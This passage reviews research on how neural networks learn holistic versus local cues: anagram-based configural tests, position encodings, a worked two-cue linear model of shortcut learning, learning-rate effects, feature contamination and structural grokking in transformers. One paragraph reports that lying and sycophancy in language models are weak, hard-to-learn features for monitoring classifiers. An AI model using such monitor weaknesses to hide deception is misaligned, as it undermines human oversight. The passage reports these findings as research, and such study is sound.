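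The first restriction is much more severe than the second. Counting horizontal and vertical steps, at most 13 patches lie within two steps of any patch, including the patch itself. The first restriction therefore removes at least 243 of the 256 possible sources of information, while the second removes at most 13. A fairer comparison would allow each patch the same number of near or distant sources. Patches also count as "distant" from only three steps away, which is 42 pixels, less than the width of one 64-pixel anagram piece. So the middle blocks need information from beyond a patch's immediate surroundings, but this doesn't establish that they need it from the far side of the animal.

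Restricting a single block might have too little effect in a deeper network, so Doshi and colleagues also restricted all blocks before a chosen point, or all blocks after it, in four sizes of DINOv2. They plotted how much the final summary token changed as they moved that point. Both curves were steepest in the middle blocks at every size. This is better evidence than the curves crossing near the middle, because they had to cross somewhere. One starts with no blocks restricted and ends with all of them restricted, and the other does the reverse.

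### From shared pieces to shared objects

ResNet-50 and other convolutional networks have no attention to restrict. To compare them with transformers, Doshi and colleagues measured how similar a network's activations were for three kinds of image pair, with 60 pairs of each kind:

| Pair | Pieces | Animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anagram | Same | Different, such as a wolf and an elephant |
| Control | Different | Different, matched to the anagram pair |
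| Same animal | Different | Same, such as two wolves |

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, which had a CSS of 77.78%, the anagram pairs, which share all 16 pieces, were the most similar. Just past the middle of the network, same-animal pairs became more similar than controls, and in the later layers they overtook the anagram pairs. By the end, anagram pairs were no more similar than controls. In ResNet-50, anagram pairs remained the most similar in every layer, and same-animal pairs had only a slight advantage over controls at the end.

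Across all the models, a higher CSS went with a smaller effect of shared pieces in the last layer (a correlation of −0.70) and a larger effect of the animal (0.80). The second correlation is partly built in, because CSS counts correct names and a network whose last layer groups wolves with wolves will tend to name them correctly. Two painted wolves may also share local features, such as the shape of an ear, even when they share no pieces. The decline in the effect of shared pieces is therefore more informative than the rise in the effect of the animal.

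### Keeping track of position

If middle blocks combine patches according to where they are, the network has to preserve their positions until then. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) tests this by splitting each patch's activations into three parts:

activation = overall average + position part + content part.

The overall average covers all images and positions. The position part is the average across images at one position, minus the overall average. The content part is whatever remains.

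Suppose a neuron's activations at the left and right positions are 5 and 1 for one image, and 3 and 3 for another. The overall average is 3. The left position averages 4 and the right averages 2, so their position parts are +1 and −1. Subtracting the overall average and the position parts from the activations leaves content parts of +1 and −1 for the first image, and −1 and +1 for the second.

The paper applies this method to a supervised ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2-B/14, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In DINOv2, the position parts kept the two-dimensional layout of the image through the middle layers. In the supervised model, they collapsed to nearly one dimension by mid-depth, so the network no longer fully represented where its patches were. Probes recovered position almost perfectly from the early layers of both models. Their accuracy stayed high for longer in DINOv2 but fell to about 20%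 in both models by the end.

Probes trained on the content parts alone couldn't recover position. The paper treats this as confirmation that the split works, but the evidence is weak because subtracting each position's average removes most of what a simple probe could use, even if position still affects the activations in other ways. The position part can also contain content that is common at that position. If photographs usually have sky at the top, the average activation there reflects sky as well as height.

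In their 2026 conference abstract, Doshi and colleagues use this kind of analysis to describe how models with a high CSS keep position geometrically intact into the deeper layers, while distant patches add context to the content. An earlier workshop paper, *Local to Contextually-Local Representations* (2025), reports that attention heads gradually shift from nearby to distant patches. Models with a low CSS lose information about where content is early on.

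That paper also reports that adding register tokens to vision transformers kept patches better tied to their positions and improved holistic processing. Register tokens are extra lists of activations that belong to no patch. Without them, vision transformers often overwrite patches that contain little information with information about the whole image, and those patches lose their link to a place. Registers give the network somewhere else to store this information.

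The way a network encodes position also seems to matter. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate list of numbers for each location, while relative encodings make attention depend on the offset between two patches. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, does this by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key, treated as points on a plane, by an angle proportional to position. Along one dimension, if a query at position m rotates by mθ and a key at position n by nθ, their dot product depends on position only through (m − n)θ. The same spatial relation between two parts of an animal can therefore have the same effect on attention wherever the animal appears in the image.

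| Position encoding in a supervised ViT-B/16 | CSS |
| --- | --- |
| Separate list for each location (standard) | 23.61% |
| Relative | 38.89% |
| RoPE | 51.38% |
| RoPE and separate lists | 51.38% |
| Mixed RoPE | 48.61% |
| Mixed RoPE and separate lists | 52.77% |

Small samples are unlikely to explain a gap this large. When Doshi and colleagues retested their 86 models on 1,440 pairs, the scores correlated at 0.99 with those from the original 72. But they don't report whether the variants in the table shared a training recipe, so some of the gap may come from other differences. The result still shows that networks trained only to predict labels can reach a CSS of about 50%.

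### Gestalt effects and a conflicting ranking

Psychologists use the term Gestalt for the way people organise separate visual elements into wholes. In the Kanizsa illusion, for example, three black discs with missing wedges make people see a triangle that isn't there. Li, Wen and colleagues looked for similar effects in models trained by masked autoencoding (MAE), which hides part of an image and trains the network to reconstruct the missing pixels (*From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, 2025).

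Researchers extracted the directions along which the activations varied most and coloured each part of the image by its values along them. In a vision transformer trained with MAE, some attention heads separated an illusory triangle from its background when the discs at its corners lined up, but not when they were misaligned. The model also grouped nearby squares, treated dots along a curve as one object and usually assigned convex shapes to the foreground. On 1,495 ordinary photographs, the main direction separated objects from backgrounds in this transformer. The same happened in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, when it was also trained with MAE, so such effects don't require attention.

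Li and colleagues then built a test called DiSRT. Each trial contains a photograph and two scrambled versions of it that keep its local texture statistics but not its layout. The model's choice is the image whose final activations differ most from the other two, and the correct choice is the photograph. MAE and CLIP models did much better than models trained on labels, and some beat the 32 human participants. Further training (fine-tuning) on ImageNet labels lowered the scores. Keeping only the strongest 20% of activations raised one fine-tuned model's score from 69.8 to 94.6, and raised the score of a ConvNeXt trained only on labels from 62.1 to 88.1.

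These results conflict with the CSS results in two ways. DINOv2 scored well below MAE and CLIP on DiSRT, but it is among the best models on CSS. Keeping only the strongest activations had little or no effect on CSS, although Doshi and colleagues tested this in older networks, AlexNet and VGG-16.

The two tests require different abilities. A network can pass DiSRT without recognising anything, because its final activations only need to distinguish an intact photograph from scrambled ones. Local traces of the scrambling could be enough for that. Li and colleagues found that some attention heads in the early layers of label-trained transformers scored almost 100%, which is surprising if the test requires processing the whole image. Testing untrained networks and BagNets would help to rule out a local solution.

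Fine-tuning may explain another part of the disagreement. Doshi and colleagues tested MAE models with classifiers fine-tuned on labels, and Li and colleagues found that such fine-tuning weakens sensitivity to layout. If fine-tuning changed the rest of the network as well as the classifier, the MAE models may have had better holistic features before it than their CSS suggests. Li and colleagues describe the link between Gestalt effects and sensitivity to layout as correlational.

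### Training on tasks that require arrangement

Existing models differ from one another in many ways at once, but researchers can train small networks on data where they control which cues are useful. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, trained networks on patterns of four handwritten letters. The classes differed only in their letters in a local task, and only in how the same letters were arranged in a configural task.

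The networks trained on between 4 and 20 classes, with the total number of images held constant. They then saw one example of each of four new classes and had to match a rotated or shrunken pattern to the right class. With enough training classes, they did well on both tasks. When the test patterns used letters absent from training, performance fell sharply on the local task but hardly changed on the configural task.

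This is direct evidence that a holistic feature can stay stable when its parts change. However, the feature may be simpler than the ones anagrams require. A network could encode which places contain a letter but not which letter each place contains, in which case new letters would make little difference.

When both cues identified the class during training, the networks relied more on arrangement than on the letters. Early layers responded mainly to letters and later layers to arrangement. A similar shift appeared in the anagram analysis, but this network was a ResNet-50, so convolutional networks can make the shift when the training task rewards it. The arrangements varied less than the handwriting, which may have made them the easier cue. When Jang and colleagues moved the letters slightly at random, the preference for arrangement weakened only a little.

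Training on faces had a similar effect. Jang and colleagues tested networks on computer-generated faces that differed in their features or in how those features were arranged. Networks trained to identify people from rotated and resized photographs did better with differences in arrangement, while networks trained on ImageNet did not. An earlier study, *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, also found that two face-trained networks with different architectures detected changes in the layout of a face.

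With training only on upright, full-size faces, the preference for arrangement remained when test faces changed size but disappeared when they were rotated. How far the feature carried over therefore depended partly on the variation in the training images, not only on the face task.

### Which training objectives produce the mechanism?

Doshi and colleagues attribute a high CSS mainly to training objectives that require local and global views of an image to agree. DINOv2 trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network. The student receives small crops of an image while the teacher receives large ones, so the student has to infer something about the whole from a part. Matching images with captions may have a similar effect, because a caption describes the whole scene. Doshi and colleagues think that reconstructing missing pixels is not enough by itself.

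Doshi and colleagues' comparison can't establish this, because the models differ in much more than their objectives. DINOv2 learned from 142 million selected images, over 100 times as many as ImageNet contains, and DINOv2-B/14 uses smaller patches than ViT-B/16. The researchers also used trained classifiers to get answers from most models, but matched SigLIP's activations to written category names. Separating these causes would require training one architecture on the same images for the same time with each objective, then measuring CSS in the same way.

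In a smaller comparison of this kind, Jang and colleagues found that networks trained with a standard classification loss relied more on arrangement than networks trained to place each image near the average of its class. The training objective can therefore change which cue a network relies on, even when the data are the same. Training on labels does not always suppress holistic features, and its effect probably depends on whether local cues are enough to predict the labels.

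*Learning Object Focused Attention* (Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki, 2025) adds a penalty to the training objective when a patch attends to patches outside its object. The paper reports better accuracy on unfamiliar images and greater use of object shape. However, the penalty requires object outlines during training, so the method adds information as well as changing the objective. The penalty also pushes each patch to give equal weight to every patch of the same object. This should help a network ignore the background, but an equal average contains no information about how the patches are arranged unless they encode their positions.

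Agreement between local and global views can also improve robustness without holistic features. In *Seeing the Whole in the Parts in Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Aubret, Teulière and Triesch (2025) added an objective that makes the activations for each region of an image resemble those for the whole image. With the same ImageNet photographs and an ordinary ResNet-50, this raised accuracy from 70.1% to 71.4%. A version whose local activations each covered at most 99 × 99 pixels, about a fifth of the image, reached 71.5%. Averaging those local activations, which discards their arrangement, still gave 71.2%.

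Aubret and colleagues report that their method also made networks more robust to noise and small adversarial changes. They suggest this is because the local activations became more redundant. If a trunk and a tusk each produce activations typical of an elephant, the network can lose one and still recognise the animal, even if it does not encode where the two belong.

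## Why do networks often learn an easy cue before a reliable one?

A network can learn to use the arrangement of parts when training rewards it, but in most training sets local cues also predict many of the labels. The network may then rely on a local cue even if the arrangement predicts the labels more reliably. One reason is that gradient descent learns some cues much faster than others, which can happen even in a linear model with two inputs.

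### A worked example with two cues

The model is an illustration and doesn't describe any real network. Suppose the label y is +1 for a wolf and −1 for a husky, with both equally common. The reliable cue, x₂, always equals y. The easy cue is x₁ = 3s, where s is +1 or −1 and equals y in 90% of cases. The easy cue is therefore less accurate but three times as large, much as a snowy background may fill more of a photograph than the animal does. The model's output is

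f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and its answer is the sign of f. Both weights start at zero, and training lowers the average of ½(f − y)² in small steps. If t is the number of steps multiplied by their size, the weights change at the rates

dw₁/dt = 2.4 − 9w₁ − 2.4w₂
dw₂/dt = 1 − 2.4w₁ − w₂.

The 9 is the average of x₁², and the 2.4 is the average of x₁y, which is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1). At the start, w₁ grows 2.4 times as fast as w₂, and each unit of w₁ changes the output three times as much as a unit of w₂.

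The matrix [[9, 2.4], [2.4, 1]] determines what happens next. Its eigenvalues are 5 ± √21.76, or about 9.665 and 0.335. Each eigenvalue λ belongs to a direction, a fixed combination of the two weights, and the remaining error along that direction shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). The fast direction, (0.96, 0.27), raises both weights but mainly w₁. The slow direction, (−0.27, 0.96), replaces the easy cue with the reliable one. The model learns the fast direction about 29 times faster, with a time constant of 0.1 compared with 3 for the slow one. Adding the two parts gives

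w₁ = 0.257(e^(−0.335t) − e^(−9.665t))
w₂ = 1 − 0.929e^(−0.335t) − 0.071e^(−9.665t).

The table shows the outputs for a wolf, where the right answer is +1.

| t | w₁ | w₂ | Output when the cues agree | Output when they conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.86 | −0.43 |
| 1.6 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
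| No limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At t = 0.5, the easy cue supplies three quarters of the output when the cues agree. The model is then right in 90% of cases and wrong whenever the cues conflict. It begins to get the conflicting cases right at about t = 1.6, which is about 15 times the fast time constant, and the weights eventually settle at (0, 1).

The second stage is slow because only the conflicting cases change the model much. If they made up 1% of the data instead of 10%, the turning point would come at about t = 16.

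Now suppose s always equals y. The matrix becomes [[9, 3], [3, 1]], with eigenvalues of 10 and 0, and the weights settle at (0.3, 0.1). The output is exactly right for every training example, so the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing. For a wolf with the husky's easy cue, the output is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, which is wrong. Further training can correct this only if the data include cases in which the cues disagree.

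Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a similar conclusion by treating learning as compression. In their account, a learner minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe its rule and the labels that the rule gets wrong. If a rule is right 90% of the time, describing its errors takes about 0.47 bits per example. A perfect rule that takes 1,000 more bits to state therefore gives a shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. If the simple rule is never wrong in training, its total description is always shorter. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved between features in the order this theory predicts on a partly synthetic benchmark.

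Conflicting cases also matter for image networks. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained ResNet-18 to tell land birds from water birds in images that paste each bird onto a land or water background. When bird and background were uncorrelated in the training images, the network correctly classified 98% of land birds on water and 84% of water birds on land. Accuracy fell to 78% and 46% when these conflicting cases made up only 5% of each class, and to 34% and 22% when there were none. The network still did better than the linear model, which gets every conflicting case wrong, probably because the network had already learned about birds from ImageNet.

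### What makes a cue easy?

More generally, a network learns faster along directions with larger eigenvalues of its neural tangent kernel (NTK). Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that a shortcut shared by most training examples tends to correspond to a large eigenvalue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for when a network learns the shortcut first: the shortcut's strength × (2 × its rate of agreement with the label − 1) must exceed the reliable cue's strength. The two-cue model meets this condition, since 3 × (2 × 0.9 − 1) = 2.4 and the reliable cue's strength is 1.

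Besides size, simplicity can make a cue easy. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. One piece is enough if positive values mean one class and negative values the other, but classes that alternate in five bands need four.

When one simple cue and many banded cues all predicted the label perfectly, networks used only the simple one. Scrambling all the banded cues did not change the networks' answers, even when there were 249 such cues. Without the simple cue, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the banded cues, so those cues were not too hard to learn. Shah and colleagues call this preference for the simple cue simplicity bias.

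The same pattern appeared with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four image networks relied on the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes that networks ignore the photograph completely. It treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, and reports that networks generally do respond to the photograph.

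In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They trained a ResNet-18 on images that each contained a circle and a square, whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied too heavily on the larger object, even when its colour was less predictive. In images of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network rely more on the bird. Availability may therefore explain part of networks' preference for texture and backgrounds, which often cover much of an image.

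Some cues are easier to decode than others even before a network is trained. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained probes on networks with random weights and recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. When two of these properties predicted the label equally well, training favoured the one that had been easier to recover from the untrained network. Training therefore favoured shape over texture, whereas cue-conflict tests suggest the opposite for networks trained on ImageNet, so neither property is easier in general.

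In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a network an easy cue that a single linear layer could extract and a hard cue that depended on a combination of inputs. The network relied more on the easy cue even when it was right only 80% of the time and the hard cue was right 90%. Easy cues also led to more similar representations across training runs with different seeds, which is another reason not to treat agreement between runs as a sign of reliability.

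Holistic features are often at a disadvantage for a related reason. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training itself, reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between the averages of classes, then how inputs vary together, and only later more complex statistics. Averages alone can't separate matches from mismatches in the two-pixel image. *Position* adds that some of this apparent bias may come from the data, because simple patterns may also occur more often. Competing grammar rules may also differ in how often they occur in the data.

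### Feature strength in language models

Researchers have also tried to measure which cues language models favour by training classifiers on texts in which two properties always occurred together. For example, they trained classifiers on Spanish code and English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. The classifiers sorted the new texts by language rather than by whether they were code.

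The researchers ran 1,326 such contests among 37 properties, using the small model Qwen3-1.7B. They gave each property a single number, its feature strength, so that the difference between two strengths predicted which property a classifier would follow and how firmly. Strengths fitted with one pair left out predicted the winner of that pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes.

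For probes, a property's strength depended mostly on how much it changed the model's average activations. This matches the linear model, where the larger cue gets the larger weight if the cues never disagree. Activations predicted strength less well in fine-tuned models, and a property's strength in probes correlated only weakly with its strength in fine-tuned models, so strength depends on the training method as well as the property. Telling the model which property to use often changed what a fine-tuned classifier learned but barely affected the probes.

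Lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest properties, which is a concern for anyone training a monitor to detect them. But the results are preliminary, because language models wrote most of the test passages and AI agents ran most of the experiments without detailed human review of the code.

### Where the linear model stops being a guide

In the linear model, making the easy cue larger delays learning of the reliable cue but doesn't change the final answers, as long as the cues sometimes disagree. Hermann and colleagues found that trained linear networks were indeed nearly unbiased. They measured bias against a statistically optimal classifier, since it can be sensible to give a less reliable cue some weight. Adding one nonlinear layer created a bias towards the more available cue, and more layers increased it.

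The reliable cue in the worked example is also perfect, which is unrealistic. Suppose we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to x₂, so that its sign is right about 98% of the time. The final weights are then about (0.11, 0.59), and the model is right in only 81% of cases where the cues conflict, however long it trains. Lim and colleagues show more generally that variation within groups of examples can leave a shortcut with a large influence after training.

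Neural networks can also memorise the exceptions to a simple cue without learning a more reliable one. Shah and colleagues tested this with a simple cue that was right 95% of the time and several banded cues that were always right. The networks fitted 98% to 100% of the training examples, so they must have learned the right answers to most of the exceptions. But they were right on only about 95% of new examples, and their accuracy fell to chance when the simple cue was scrambled, which shows that they had not learned the banded cues. Conflicting cases are therefore necessary for longer training to help, but they may not be enough.

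LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, give a theoretical analysis of a network with one hidden layer that has to learn a holistic feature, whether two pixels match. A third pixel usually agrees with the label. Because a match depends on both pixels, a network with small random weights makes little progress on learning it at first, but it can use the third pixel immediately.

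The network learns the easy cue, the third pixel, exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples confidently, they produce little gradient, so its feature for the reliable cue, whether the pixels match, stays weak. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if examples where the two cues conflict are rare enough, the network misclassifies almost all of them, even with enough data to learn the reliable cue if the shortcut were absent. They also give preliminary evidence that when such examples make up a constant share of the data, the network eventually learns the reliable cue but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. In the linear model, by contrast, the weight on the easy cue falls to zero.

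### How the learning rate changes the outcome

The learning rate is the size of each training step. In the linear model, any rate small enough for training to settle leads to the same final weights. In neural networks, the learning rate can make a large difference, as Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues report in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025). They trained networks on data with an easy cue that was usually right and a harder one that was always right, then tested most of the networks on data where the easy cue no longer predicted the label. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, up to the point where training became unstable.

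| Network | Reliable cue | Easy cue | Lowest accuracy across learning rates | Highest accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Shape of a digit | Its colour | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Left digit | Brighter right digit | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Object in a photograph | Digit beside it | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Swin, a vision transformer | Gender in a photograph | Hair colour | 40.9% | 48.2% |

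The last row gives accuracy on the group of photographs that the transformer classified worst. That accuracy improved much less than accuracy on the digits.

Barsbey and colleagues suggest that high learning rates reduce a network's reliance on an easy cue by making it confidently wrong on examples where that cue conflicts with the correct label. The network learns the easy cue first at any learning rate, but large steps make its weights and outputs grow quickly. The usual classification loss penalises confident mistakes heavily and confident right answers hardly at all, so the conflicting examples come to dominate training.

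When a network relies on an easy cue, the few examples that conflict with the cue make up more of the loss as the network grows more confident. Take a case with two classes, and let m be the gap between the network's scores for them. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)) for a right answer and ln(1 + e^m) for a wrong one. Suppose 2.5% of examples conflict with the easy cue, and the network gets only those wrong. They account for about 10% of the total loss if m is 1, and 95% if m is 5. Training then pushes the network strongly away from the easy cue.

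In support of this explanation, Barsbey and colleagues found that networks were more accurate when conflicting examples had at some point made up a larger share of the loss. This is a correlation, and they acknowledge that they can't fully explain the mechanism. Changing other settings gave improvements similar to those from a high learning rate. On the coloured digits, a ResNet reached 92.2% accuracy with the best learning rate, 91.2% with the best momentum (how much each step carries over from earlier ones) and 90.3% with the best batch size (the number of examples per step).

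Once the networks had fitted every training example, further training hardly changed their test accuracy. In a separate experiment on ordinary photographs, nearly all the benefit of a high learning rate came from the first 1,000 steps. In the linear model, by contrast, the reliable cue keeps gaining influence until the easy cue has none.

The method for computing each step can also affect which cue a network learns first. In the linear model, learning both directions at the same speed would take the weights straight from (0, 0) to (0, 1), without ever favouring the easy cue. Muon, a recent alternative to ordinary gradient descent, learns features more evenly. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares the two on handwritten digits with one added pixel that acts as a shortcut. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but ordinary gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, which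 made the digit the more dominant cue.

### Features unrelated to the label

A network can also learn features that don't help it predict the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) came to this problem in *Feature Contamination* through an experiment with the image encoders of CLIP and similar models, which perform well under many distribution shifts. They trained new networks of the same design to reproduce these encoders' activations, so the new networks didn't have to discover good features from labels.

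The student networks did about as well as their teachers on familiar kinds of images but much worse on unfamiliar ones. On the shifted versions of ImageNet, the students closed only about half the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the teachers. They did even worse on photographs from wildlife cameras and on a collection of images in different styles.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a process they call feature contamination. Suppose the brightness of the background is a number z that averages 0.5 for both wolves and huskies. Early in training, a neuron that provides evidence for "wolf" might be active for 90% of wolves and 10% of huskies. With the common nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero, an image changes the neuron's incoming weights only if the neuron is active. Wolves push its weight on brightness up and huskies push it down. If the classes are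 equally common and brightness doesn't affect which images activate the neuron, the average push is

½ × 0.9 × 0.5 − ½ × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The neuron therefore learns to respond to brightness, even though brightness doesn't help tell the animals apart. In a linear network, every image affects the weights, so the two pushes are equal and cancel out. This is why the two-cue model can't show feature contamination.

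This can make a good feature unstable. If the neuron has also learned the shape of a wolf, a much darker background could lower its total input below zero. The neuron would then output zero, and later layers would lose its information about shape. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can reach near-zero training error and still fail in this way.

The proof requires the unrelated property to have a non-zero average and the shift to reverse its sign, which is a severe change. The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Adding red borders to photographs at random affected the colours of the features a ResNet learned. Neurons in trained student networks also responded to fewer classes than neurons in untrained networks, as the theory predicts.

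Feature contamination may not be the main reason the students failed. The students were trained to match their teachers' activations only on training images, and a student could have done so using cues that happened to occur together in those images. Zhang and colleagues argue that any misleading correlations in the teacher's features should harm both networks equally, but the student could still have relied on different cues to reproduce the same activations.

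### Where shortcuts are stored

If a shortcut occupied its own neurons, researchers could remove it after training. Le and colleagues looked for such neurons in networks that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. In their training images, coloured patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions but never beside a malignant one. When the researchers added a patch to images of malignant lesions, ResNet-18 identified 37% of the lesions and ViT-B/16 identified 16%. Without a patch, ResNet-18 identified 57%.

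Le and colleagues identified the image region that each neuron in the last hidden layer responded to, then scored the neuron by the fraction of that region inside the patch. In ResNet-18, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons responded to the patch and others to the lesion, but many switched between the two from image to image. When the neurons with scores above 0.7 were turned off, accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose only from 37% to 40%.

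Retraining the final layer on data with a balanced mix of patches and diagnoses worked much better, raising accuracy to 71% in ResNet-18 and 76% in ViT-B/16. The layers below were unchanged, so they must already have contained useful information about the lesions that the original final layers failed to use properly. The average patch score barely changed in ResNet-18, so retraining seems to have combined the existing features differently without removing the shortcut. Retraining also required examples of the combination of patch and diagnosis that was missing from the original data.

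The shortcut was harder to find in the vision transformer. No clear group of neurons in its last layer responded mainly to the coloured patch, and some attention heads connected the parts of the image showing the lesion with those showing the patch. This may mean the transformer mixes the two features more thoroughly. The scores can't establish that, because they depend on heatmaps of where in the image each neuron responds, and the transformer's heatmaps were more spread out.

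In ResNet-18, the shortcut also extended into earlier layers. Le and colleagues removed weights throughout the network that mattered mainly for benign lesions with patches. Accuracy on malignant lesions then became nearly the same with and without a patch, but it fell from 57% to about 49% on those without one. Some of the weights that encoded the patch had also helped the network recognise cancer.

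## How does longer training move a language model from surface cues to sentence structure?

In the learning-rate experiments, networks that had fitted every training example hardly improved with further training. But small transformers sometimes improve long after they have fitted the training data, with their accuracy on new examples rising from near zero to almost 100%. Researchers call this grokking and often study it with simple arithmetic.

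Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and returns to 0 after 96. Dividing x by y means finding the number z for which y × z, divided by 97, leaves the remainder x. For example, 3/5 is 20, because 5 × 20 is 100, which leaves a remainder of 3. Since y can't be 0, there are 97 × 96 = 9,312 problems. As in the two-pixel image, either input alone gives almost no clue to the answer.

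In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on some of these problems and tested it on others. It got at least 99% of the training problems right in under 1,000 steps, but for tens of thousands of steps after that it got almost none of the test problems right. It reached 99% on the test problems after about 79,000 steps.

The network had been changing gradually before its accuracy suddenly rose. Sheppard and colleagues recorded individual neurons' activations for every pair of x and y and plotted them as square images. These images showed highly regular patterns by the time the network could generalise, but blurred and partial versions had appeared much earlier. Test accuracy can fail to reflect such progress because it counts only the network's top answer, and a half-formed feature may make the right answer more likely without putting it first.

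Training can keep changing a network that makes no mistakes because the usual classification loss never reaches zero. Sheppard and colleagues also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. Weight decay speeds up grokking but isn't essential to it, and adding a penalty that favours regular activations speeds it up further. The test problems came from the same source as the training problems, so this kind of grokking is in-distribution generalisation and isn't evidence that a feature stays stable under distribution shift.

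### From word order to sentence structure

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found a similar delay on sentences with unfamiliar structures and called it structural grokking. One of their tasks was question formation. English turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. A network can choose the auxiliary with a word-order rule, which moves the first one in the sentence, or a structural rule, which moves the one that belongs to the main verb. Both rules move "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

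The rules turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The structural rule again moves "does", which is correct. The word-order rule moves "doesn't", which belongs to "sing", and produces an ungrammatical question. Both rules fit the training data perfectly because they give the same result for every question in it. They give different results for every question in the OOD test, where only the first word of the network's answer counts. A network that always follows the word-order rule therefore scores 0%, and one that always follows the structural rule scores 100%.

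Murty and colleagues trained transformers from ten seeds for 300,000 steps. Accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off early, when average accuracy on out-of-distribution questions was still below 40%. Longer training raised that average to about 80%, and several seeds came close to 100%. Earlier researchers had concluded that transformers can't learn the structural rule, partly because they ended training once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence stopped improving.

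Network depth mattered as well as training time. Among networks with 2 to 10 layers, most seeds succeeded at an intermediate depth, while very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. Murty and colleagues also measured how closely a tree-shaped calculation, which combines words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, could reproduce each network's activations. The match was closest at the most successful depth. But in networks of every depth, including those that failed the test, the best-matching trees came close to the correct grammatical ones. As with the probes for counting, a network can contain information about structure without using it to produce its answers.

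### Two rules in one network

The training questions contain no evidence in favour of the structural rule, so a network must get it elsewhere. In half of the training examples, the network repeats a statement instead of turning it into a question, and some of these statements resemble the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing. A language model also learns to predict every word of the input statement. After "My unicorn who doesn't sing", it helps to know that the next verb belongs to the unicorn.

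Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, compared five training objectives on five grammar tasks. Only ordinary language modelling gave high out-of-distribution accuracy on all of them. On English question formation, it averaged 76%, compared with 60% for the best version whose loss covered only the output and not the input statement. The restricted loss did as well as language modelling on two other tasks, so learning to predict the input isn't always necessary.

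Ahuja and colleagues then looked for parts of a network that followed each rule. They took a network after 15,000 steps, when its OOD accuracy was 30%, and switched off some of its attention heads without changing any weights. With one set of heads left on, the network scored 100% on the OOD questions. With another set, it scored 0% on them but still answered the in-distribution questions perfectly. The network could therefore apply either rule, depending on which heads were active.

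The search for the structural heads used 100 out-of-distribution questions, so it could have created the structural rule instead of finding it. This is unlikely, because the search failed on networks with random weights and on networks whose training data included questions that fit only the word-order rule.

Ahuja and colleagues could still find both selections at the end of training, although the whole network had come to follow the structural rule more often. Structural grokking therefore seems to change the balance between the two rules without erasing the word-order rule. Similarly, the small network that LaBonte and Muthukumar studied kept its shortcut in a separate group of neurons. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 questions that fit only the structural rule, they could no longer find heads that followed the word-order rule.

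### Which sentences teach the structural rule?

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained six-layer transformers from 50 seeds for 300,000 steps each. They varied only the statements in the training data that the networks had to repeat, and kept the question examples, architecture and objective the same.

The important difference was centre embedding, where one clause interrupts another. "Who doesn't sing" interrupts the main clause about the unicorn, while the extra clause in the sentence about the dogs comes at the end.

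| Statements to repeat | Result on OOD questions |
| --- | --- |
| None | None of the 50 seeds learned the structural rule |
| No centre embedding | None of the 50 seeds learned it, and accuracy was about 25% |
| 1% with centre embedding | About 0%, as the word-order rule predicts |
| 99% with centre embedding | Structural rule, but much less reliably than with 100% |
| 100% with centre embedding | Strong preference for the structural rule |

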